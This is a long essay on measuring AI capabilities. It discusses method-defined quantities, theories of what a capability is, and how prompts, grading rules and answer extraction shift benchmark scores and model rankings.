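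pH meets all four. Kjeldahl protein has an internationally agreed method but fails on stability, because of the conversion factors, and on its place in the calibration chain. Grain moisture also fails, though the report is inconsistent about why. Its text blames the lack of an agreed international standard, while its summary table accepts that there is agreement and finds the quantity unstable. Failing doesn't make a number useless, and a country can still run its grain trade on its own oven method. CCQM's advice in such cases is to look for a narrower definition that would pass.

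The first criterion concerns the committee's own work, but evaluators could adapt the other three to benchmark scores. For agreement, they would need a published protocol that several organisations accept and that a stranger could carry out. JCGM notes that a measurement procedure is usually detailed enough for an operator to perform the measurement, while a measurement method is a broader category. "Multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning" describes a method. Epoch AI compared public implementations of GPQA Diamond, which are procedures. Their prompts and default temperatures differ, so "GPQA Diamond score" is as ambiguous as "moisture in grain".

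A score with undocumented settings does not define a quantity, because nobody can repeat the procedure that produced it. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) reports that the researchers who built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a software library for running benchmarks, had frequently struggled to reproduce published results.

Stability over time depends heavily on the grader. A set of automatic tests can stay stable if someone archives it with the software it needs, but a commercial language model is unlikely to, because its developer can update or withdraw it. Chemistry has a similar problem with ELISA, which uses antibodies to measure proteins in blood. Different test kits give different results, and CCQM also lists property rights as an obstacle.

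When a model that was tested under a protocol is retired, its old score is still a result of that protocol, though nobody can check it any more. If the retired model was the grader, the protocol can no longer be run as defined, and scores from a replacement grader count as a new quantity until someone shows that the two graders give the same marks.

Even a model that remains on sale may change, so its name alone does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers can serve one underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example by storing its weights less precisely or limiting how much text it can take in.

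Read strictly, the rule against depending on a specific material would exclude every benchmark, because a benchmark is a specific set of tasks. Evaluators could reasonably relax the rule, since files can be copied exactly and don't decay. But if developers train a model on the tasks or their answers, the same files no longer test it in the same way. Keeping the tasks private reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

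Most benchmarks would have trouble meeting the calibration criterion. For pH, laboratories use the Harned cell to assign values to primary buffer solutions, use those to assign values to secondary and tertiary ones, and then calibrate ordinary glass electrodes. A benchmark's maintainers could build a similar but shorter chain by running a few models with downloadable weights under a reference protocol and publishing the score for every task. Other evaluators would have to reproduce those scores before testing anything new. The International Network recommends a weaker check, in which evaluators compare early results with scores from the developer or other published evaluations and investigate large discrepancies. This can expose a badly configured model, but a developer's score is a poor reference if the developer used a different protocol.

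### Several institutes, one test

Chemists often assess a procedure by sending portions of one sample to several laboratories. Government AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore did something similar in October and November 2024, when they all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called, published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

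On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore got 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The teams then shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

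The UK's score remained 1.6 points below the US score. The two teams reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5, which match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance is a weaker explanation than that figure suggests, because both teams used the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot account for the gap. The US and Singapore also used the same eight examples, while the UK apparently used others, which may explain the remaining gap.

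The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Team | Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

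No one had made a mistake, because the teams had measured three method-defined quantities. On GSM8K they wanted to run the same test but had not settled every detail beforehand, so they completed the definition after seeing the results. They later discussed registering their methods before testing. Tal argues that evidence alone cannot separate error from a difference in quantity. Evaluators could separate them with a complete written protocol, because a run that departs from the protocol is in error, while a run that follows another protocol measures a different quantity.

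*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison involving AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each institute then varied some of the settings. The main report gives results by model and benchmark, not by institute, so it doesn't show how closely the institutes' results matched when they followed the same procedure.

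Only the change in temperature made much difference to the success rate. On one benchmark, model E's average score fell by 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while model F was much less sensitive. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues suggest that model F may have been less sensitive because its other sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. If so, a protocol that specifies the temperature but not these settings is incomplete.

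The exercise also uncovered faults in the test materials. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend excluding results affected by such mistakes. But if the measured quantity is defined by its procedure, a wrong file name in the published benchmark is part of that procedure. Correcting the name is sensible, but it creates a new version of the benchmark whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

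Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, in nine languages. Human graders and two language models judged the same records of the agents' actions. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Replacing the human graders with either model would therefore change the measured quantity considerably. The humans sometimes disagreed among themselves too, so stating that people did the grading doesn't fully specify the grading rule either.

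### What evaluators should state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, voluntary guidelines for testing language models and agents. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July guide still cites this draft. NIST's more recent document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different type of study.

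The International Network builds on AI 800-2 and gives outside evaluators a detailed list. Before testing, they should state why they are running the evaluation and give a precise, operational definition of what they want to measure. They should then record:

- the model's version and provider, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompt templates, sampling settings and reasoning effort;
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them;
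- the scoring configuration and the exact version of the evaluation code.

Evaluators should also keep complete logs from the model and any model that grades it, and give the evaluation a new version number when its design changes. Doing all this would satisfy most of NIST's older rule for method-defined quantities. The remaining step is to include the protocol in the score's name, so that a headline reads "60 under P, version 2" rather than "60".

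Following AI 800-2, the International Network treats comparability as a principle of protocol design and insists that evaluators grade every model's output in the same way. But it allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Scores obtained with different prompts do not come from one procedure in the ordinary sense. An evaluator could restore a common procedure by using the same rule to tune every model's prompts, including how much effort to spend on each model and which tasks to use for practice. The scores would then depend partly on the skill of whoever did the tuning.

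### Comparison within one protocol

Once the measurand is defined as the score under P, evaluators can compare models A and B without a theory of coding ability. Model B passed 120 more of the 2,000 tasks than model A, and the only remaining doubts are about sampling error and whether both runs followed P. A regulator or buyer could set a threshold in terms of P, just as a country can base its grain trade on a national oven method.

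In exchange, the evaluator gives up every claim beyond P. The scores may help predict how the models would do in a company's own software, but showing that they do requires evidence from that software. Converting the scores into Q scores requires evidence that a conversion rule holds.

When protocol P defines the quantity, the evaluator also loses the usual grounds for calling a score misleading. Suppose P deletes old steps, and model A loses its half-finished repairs as a result and scores 60. The deletion is part of P, just as the heat is part of an oven method, so 60 is the correct result. A score would also be correct if the model had memorised the answers in training, unless P rules that out. Someone who objects that 60 is too low for model A must have another quantity in mind, presumably an ability that the model has regardless of the protocol.

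## What kind of property a capability is

If model A has an ability that does not depend on the protocol, that ability must be a fact about what the model would do, including under protocols nobody has run. Philosophers often analyse human abilities this way. A swimmer asleep on the beach can still swim, because she would swim if she got into the water and tried.

### What a model would do if it tried

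In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try".

They start from a simpler definition, which they think most researchers use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions are roughly the protocol without its grading rule. This definition allows for the fact that a bad protocol can hide an ability, but it also counts successes that have nothing to do with the ability. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. In real tests, BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the two shared most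 of their words. It did worse on sentences that researchers wrote to defeat the shortcuts.

The condition about trying excludes these cases. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do X, without assuming it has intentions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They test this by changing the input. If a model given "23 + 34" is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the prompt is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 fails the test, because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. A model can also try to add and fail, for example if its answers change with the numbers but are always one too low.

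Harding and Sharadin hold fixed the model's parameters and architecture, the kind of task, and what counts as success. The prompt, sampling settings and scaffold can vary, since their definition of a capability requires only one set of conditions in which attempts reliably succeed. For a claim about a particular product, the evaluator also holds fixed whatever users cannot change. For example, a model behind a perfect content filter still has the general ability to write hate speech, but lacks that ability as deployed.

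To apply the analysis, an evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose that under P, model A attempts only 1,500 of the 2,000 tasks, because it lost track of the other 500 when the scaffold deleted its old steps. If it succeeds at 1,200, its success rate is 80 percent. If model B attempts 1,800 tasks and succeeds at 1,320, its rate is 73 percent, so A now leads under the protocol where it had trailed by six points. But A may have lost track mainly on the hardest tasks, which would make the tasks it attempted easier on average than B's. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks, but they don't say how narrow is too narrow.

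According to the analysis, adding worked examples to a prompt makes the model more likely to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. But if a little fine-tuning brings out a skill, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

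Developers often fine-tune models towards outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes what a model tries to do, which would explain why unusual prompts can still get harmful text from a model that normally refuses. Their analysis may misclassify a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt produces an attempt. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

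The analysis gives a yes-or-no answer only after someone decides how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. If we treat every output as an attempt and set the threshold at 70 percent, both A and B can repair code, since both reach that rate under Q. At 72 percent only A can, and at 80 percent neither can.

### Success as a function of the task

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a capability as a disposition, like fragility. An intact wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one finds out how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow. They write a disposition as

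*p*(*v* | π, θ),

where *p* stands for probability rather than protocol. The formula gives the probability of a behaviour *v*, such as a correct answer, in a context π, for a system whose relevant properties are θ. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes.

Some features of the context are task demands, which make success harder. Others are incentives, such as whether the user seems to have a good reason for asking. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as the way behaviour varies with demands, and a propensity as the way it varies with incentives. They say the context may also include the time available, the tools provided and any ambiguity in the prompt, so their π covers the whole situation, not just the test protocol.

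They illustrate the approach with arithmetic. The evaluator first proposes what makes a problem hard, perhaps the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, all of which can be counted before testing a model. The evaluator then varies these features and estimates the probability of a correct answer for each combination. Success might drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps, or decline gradually as the numbers get longer. One possible summary is the largest number of steps at which the model usually succeeds.

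A benchmark average doesn't show how a model's success rate varies with the number of steps in a problem. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of two-step problems and 30 percent of ten-step problems, while another solves 60 percent of both. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, both models score 60. If the mix changes, the second model still scores 60, but the first scores 78 when four-fifths of the problems have two steps and 42 when only one-fifth do.

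Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight yes-or-no indicators, such as whether chocolate melts in it or a person flinches at it. If five indicators give a yes, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5 percent. Hotter tea tends to get a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators were available.

They make a related objection to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability from the same table of passes and failures. A high difficulty estimate shows only that many systems failed the task. Two tasks with the same estimate may be hard for unrelated reasons, and evaluators can't use the estimate to work out how to write another task of equal difficulty. The estimates can also shift when evaluators add or remove systems, although one system's ability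 cannot depend on which others took the test. This shift matters less if the statistical model fits well, because adding systems should then change little apart from the scale's zero and unit. The objections apply only to versions without a theory of what makes tasks difficult. Psychologists who study memory, for example, have such a theory and can predict which tasks will be hard before anyone attempts them.

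Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators of AI mostly lack such a theory. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes researchers' attempt to provide one with a system called ADeLe. They score each task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is, then use a model's results to build an ability profile that predicts how the model will do on new tasks. Successful predictions are some evidence that these are the right dimensions, but a feature that merely correlates with difficulty could also predict well.

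### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish a system's competence from its performance on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance can differ from competence, as when a student who lacks competence does well by cheating or a competent student fails because of anxiety.

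Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a model can fail a test despite having the competence being tested. The test may require an irrelevant skill. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" but still answer wrongly when asked which sentence is better. The test may also allow too little computation. Researchers had an experimental model fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Processes inside a model can also interfere with one another, as when memorised answers disrupt a general method the model has learned.

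*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggested that a language model's competence might lie in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. This distinction works reasonably well for grammar, where an evaluator can compare the probabilities of two sentences. It is less helpful for repairing a program over a hundred rounds, because most of the text the model must respond to does not exist until the scaffold has carried out the model's earlier requests.

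People can also disagree about which conditions are "ideal". Some language models can solve puzzles that ask for a pattern in a string of letters, but do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models do badly unless they can run a program. If counting is part of reasoning by analogy, the program does some of the reasoning being tested; otherwise, it only removes an irrelevant obstacle.

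The same question arises for protocol P, which deletes model A's old steps. If repairing code includes coping with an incomplete record of one's work, P tests part of the ability; otherwise, P hinders the model from using it. The evaluator has to decide what the ability includes before calling the score of 60 an underestimate.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, doubts that a model has an answer before it is prompted. She argues that prompts help create what evaluators observe, based mainly on evidence from questions about values. When she asked Google's LaMDA about family, small changes in wording, such as replacing "important" with "unimportant", produced very different answers. Her argument is stronger for opinions than for code repair, where automatic tests determine success and others can check how often a model passes under each prompt. Those success rates are facts about the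 model even if it has no single underlying rate.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, questions whether a higher score, even when it indicates a more capable model, shows how much more capable that model is, because equal gains in score may represent very unequal gains in ability. The essay also considers whether people should expect less from the word "capability". It assumes that scores put models in roughly the right order, but the order can also depend on the protocol, as it does for models A and B.

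### The model or the system

An evaluator also has to decide which system the capability belongs to. Harding and Sharadin choose the bare model, without its scaffold or sampling software. They regard this choice as largely conventional, and say that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test could reasonably count as part of the model. Voudouris and colleagues accept any choice, as long as the evaluator states it. They point out that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but that a test of the boxed glass measures the glass and box together. In their formula, a scaffold contributes to θ if the evaluator counts it as part of the system, and belongs to π if the evaluator counts it as part of the test.

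*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and scaffold as a unit, because an interface that one model uses easily may be hard for another. Other researchers try to separate the model's contribution from that of other factors. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* varies the model and the scaffold independently to find the contribution of each. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, attributes a 2 to 4 percent advantage in developers' own published scores to choices such as prompt design rather than to more capable models.

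Dividing credit for a score between the model and the scaffold is straightforward only if the scaffold helps every model by about the same amount. Switching from P to Q adds 15 points to A's score and 4 to B's, so the protocol doesn't add a fixed number of points. Someone assessing danger may still need to know about the bare model, since a determined user might get around a product's protections.

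### Four quantities a score could stand for

These accounts, together with method-defined quantities, suggest four things that an evaluator might want to measure. With S(*m*, *p*) as before, they are:

- the score under one named protocol *p*₀, which is S(*m*, *p*₀);
- the mean over a stated distribution of protocols, Σ *w*(*p*) S(*m*, *p*), where the weights *w*(*p*) add up to one;
- the maximum within a stated budget *b*, which is the highest S(*m*, *p*) among protocols that cost no more than *b*;
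- the response function R(*m*, *d*, *p*), which gives the probability that the model solves a task with demands *d* under each protocol *p*.

Harding and Sharadin recommend something close to the maximum for comparing models, since they would test each model under the conditions that suit it best. Voudouris and colleagues favor the response function. In the running example, protocol Q allows twice as many rounds as P, so a small budget may cover only P.

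| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under P | 60 | 66 | B |
| Score under Q | 75 | 70 | A |
| Mean, with equal weights on P and Q | 67.5 | 68 | B |
| Maximum, if the budget covers only P | 60 | 66 | B |
| Maximum, if the budget covers both | 75 | 70 | A |

B's half-point lead on the mean is smaller than the sampling error.

The response function needs more detail than the four original scores provide. Suppose that half of the 2,000 tasks are short repairs and half are long ones, with these success rates in percent:

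| | A under P | B under P | A under Q | B under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short repairs | 85 | 80 | 86 | 82 |
| Long repairs | 35 | 52 | 64 | 58 |

Each column averages to the original score. Model A is better at short repairs under both protocols, so the crossover comes entirely from the long repairs. If "more capable" means better in every row under every protocol, neither model is more capable than the other.

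Zhang and colleagues tested models with four scaffolds on 45 tasks from SWE-bench, running each task four times, and found two models that the mean and the maximum rank differently. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview averaged 33.8 percent across the scaffolds and Kimi K2.7 averaged 29.3 percent. But with its best scaffold, Kimi reached 48.9 percent and DeepSeek only 36.1 percent. With so few tasks, chance could explain DeepSeek's lead on the mean, but the scores show how a model that does about equally well with every scaffold can have a lower maximum than one that does very well with some.

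### What each quantity leaves to convention

Naming the protocol behind a score still leaves the choice of protocol to convention, because nothing about models A and B shows whether protocol P or Q is right.

To compute the mean, evaluators have to choose both the protocols and their weights. Model A overtakes B when Q's weight exceeds 6/11, or about 55 percent. Adding trivial variations of a protocol can change the weights. If an evaluator averages Q with P and three rewordings of P that give the same scores as P, Q's weight falls to 20 percent, and B leads by 66.8 to 63.

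Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how well scores carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models, stresses that deciding which prompts are acceptable is "a substantive decision, not a technical one". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses the theory to examine whether models would keep their relative positions on safety tests with other scaffolds, and treats the four it tested as a sample of those it could have used. But there is no complete list of scaffolds to sample from. An evaluator could instead weight each protocol by how often customers use it. This gives a clear reason for the weights, but the mean can then change when customers' habits do, even if the model stays the same.

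Taking the maximum score across protocols requires no weights, but someone must still decide which protocols are eligible and whether to measure the budget in tokens, money or hours of work. If a protocol that includes the answers is eligible, every model can score 100. Harding and Sharadin's condition that the model must be trying to solve the problem rules out such a protocol, because a model that copies an answer is not trying to solve it. It is less clear whether a model is still solving the problem itself when a scaffold supplies a detailed plan. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) separates what a model could achieve in principle from what it can achieve within a finite budget, and finds that the two can rank models in opposite orders. Since nobody can try every protocol, an evaluator's best score so far is only a lower bound on the maximum, and it may keep rising with the budget.

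*State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how rewording instructions affects language models, recommends choosing between the mean and maximum score across prompts according to purpose. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product should use the best prompt's score, checked on new tasks because it may be partly due to luck. A developer who wants to show that a model works well with many wordings should report the mean. On a rhyming task, two small models tied for first place with 74 percent on their best prompts but averaged only 17 and 15 percent across all prompts.

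With a response function, evaluators don't have to choose one protocol or one mix of tasks, but they still have to decide which demands to vary, how to measure them and over what range. They also need far more data. With 18 demands and only two levels of each, they have to test 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations under every protocol, unless they have a theory of which ones they can safely leave out. Anyone who wants a single number still has to choose weights or thresholds.

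It does preserve the information needed to calculate the other three quantities for a given mix of tasks. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every success rate for A and B and still rank the models differently, because one cares about the average and the other about the best result. A company that mostly needs short repairs could choose model A under either protocol. For long repairs, it would first need to know whether its scaffold deletes old steps or summarises them.

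## Prompts, answer formats and grading rules

Changing the prompt or grading rule, even on a multiple-choice test, can change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. Sometimes the change comes from a grading error, which evaluators can fix by regrading the same answers. In other cases, the two grading rules define success differently, so the difference between the scores isn't an error.

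### Early findings on wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitals in "Passage:" and "Answer:" or the punctuation after them. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with the larger LLaMA-2-70B. When either model led by at least two points, there was a 14 percent chance that another layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

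*State of What Art?* found similar effects from rewording instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28 percent and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. On 15 of 25 tasks, the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under at least one pair of paraphrases.

Grading rules also affected scores. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was far lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to differences between three programs for running the test. The original program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer. Stanford's program, HELM, required the model to output the correct letter.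 The leaderboard's program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text.

| | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

LLaMA-65B leads under two of the rules and Falcon-40B under the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so the grading rule may not explain the whole change in ranking. A model whose most likely next word is "Zygote" fails under HELM but can pass under the original rule, where only the four answer letters count. The original rule may therefore help weak models too much. The harness's maintainers later changed it to match the original program, but Hugging Face did not think that any of the three was clearly best.

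### Rigid marking and apparent sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities they assigned to fixed answer options, and *State of What Art?* required an exact match on many of its tasks. Either rule may mark a model wrong because the prompt led it to word the correct answer differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from these scoring rules.

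Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They then compared grading by rigid rules with grading by a judge model, a language model that checks the tested model's response against the question and the correct answer.

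On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a mistake, since 12 scores that far apart have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

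The rankings also became more stable. The next table shows the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Rigid marking | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (four open models) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (four open models) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (four open models) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
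| MATH (all seven models) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The multiple-choice results don't isolate the effect of marking, because switching to the judge also changed how the model answered. Under the rigid method, the evaluators read off the probability of each option, whereas the judge marked written answers. MATH is a cleaner test because the models wrote answers in both cases. Its rigid rule, which simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, gave results as stable as the judge's. Stable results seem to depend on whether a rule recognises correct answers in different forms, which a well-written program can sometimes do.

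Average accuracy can also stay stable while the wording of the prompt changes which questions a model gets right. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's responses to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. All 12 responses got the same verdict on only 52 percent of the questions. The average stayed stable, so most of the gains and losses from rewording must have cancelled out.

### Newer models

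In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that newer models are still sensitive to some changes in the questions they are given. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and asked models to reply with a letter. For each kind of change, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy, in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

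| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Claude's small loss from paraphrasing fits Hua and colleagues' findings, while GPT-5's loss does not, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. These figures overstate the typical effect because they show the worst change of each kind, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases, but that figure includes cases where only two nearly equal models swapped places.

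Typos raise a different problem from paraphrases, because a person who can answer a question about glucose may need an extra skill to recognise "glcuose". An evaluator who wants to measure only biology knowledge can treat the typo as interference, but one who wants to know how a model copes with users who type in a hurry should keep it in the test.

Reasoning models may be less sensitive to prompt and temperature on short questions. When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much.

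Some changes to a prompt also change what the model has to do. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the baseline prompt for reasoning questions asks for only a letter, but one of the five variants, labelled a format change, tells the model to think step by step. A gap between those scores partly reflects how much written reasoning helps. Changing the answer format can also change the task. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, found that models scoring above 94 percent on multiple choice could fall below 25 percent when they had to complete a text themselves. Better marking would probably not close that gap, because recognising a painter's name among four options is easier than recalling it.

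### Finding the answer in the output

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical procedure for finding a model's answer in its response to a multiple-choice question. A program first searches the response for five patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A small language model then reads the question and response and looks for the letter. If it finds one, its result replaces the program's.

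Evaluators also need a fallback for when the search fails. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied this by grading stored outputs from five small vision-language models under different rules. In one example, a model asked whether an industrial part is defective replies, "The object is a nail." The published grading program for MMAD, the benchmark that contains the question, picks the option spelled most like the reply, here "Yes", and marks the reply correct.

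Replacing the similar-spelling fallback with a rule that marks unreadable replies wrong lowered Pixtral-12B's score from 65.6 to 44.4 and Llama-3.2-11B's from 74.1 to 52.2. The other three models always answered with a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Both rules graded some replies incorrectly. Human readers found that the model had chosen an option in only 23 percent of 110 unclear replies, yet the similar-spelling rule marked 72 percent correct. The stricter rule marked wrong the 17 percent of replies that stated the correct answer in words.

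A score can also depend on whether the evaluator includes unreadable answers in the denominator. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100 percent if only readable answers count, or 0.2 percent if all questions count. Harding and Sharadin's analysis also divides successes by attempts, so an evaluator who follows it should report the number of attempts.

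Frontier models also lose marks because of formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, requires answers in a set order, and a model that omits one line can lose the marks for every item after it. Repairing superficial faults such as extra labels, without changing the answers themselves, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

These errors affect some rankings but not others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B beats Qwen-3-32B on MMLU under pattern matching, but that a judge model and human readers both put Qwen ahead. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Rankings are at risk mainly when some models follow the required format much better than others.

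### Agreement on GPQA Diamond

Different evaluators can still get similar results. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, one from each developer, with published scores. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral had endorsed. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7 percent according to OpenAI and 84.5 percent according to Epoch AI. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the gaps was statistically significant.

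The test counts a gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times Epoch AI's standard error, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. A developer could therefore have reported a score about four to six points too high without failing the test. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average across all eight models was 0.7 points higher. That difference is small and could easily be chance.

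Comparing Epoch AI's results with the developers' question by question could reveal smaller gaps. Much of Epoch AI's standard error probably comes from which 198 questions the benchmark contains, and this comparison would remove that source of uncertainty because the developers used the same questions.

The comparison is evidence against large, widespread exaggeration of scores on this benchmark. It also suggests that ordinary differences in implementation matter little when strong models answer short questions with one clear letter. But it covers only one model per developer, and GPQA Diamond is unusually easy to grade. Two protocols that produce similar totals for strong models could still produce different ones for a weaker model that often ignores the required format.

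### Passing tests and being accepted

Grading rules for coding tasks can differ over what counts as finished work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared passing automated tests with producing code that a project would accept. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use.

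Four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. One had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked proper tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code that maintainers merge if they accept it.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who had written them. The PRs came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

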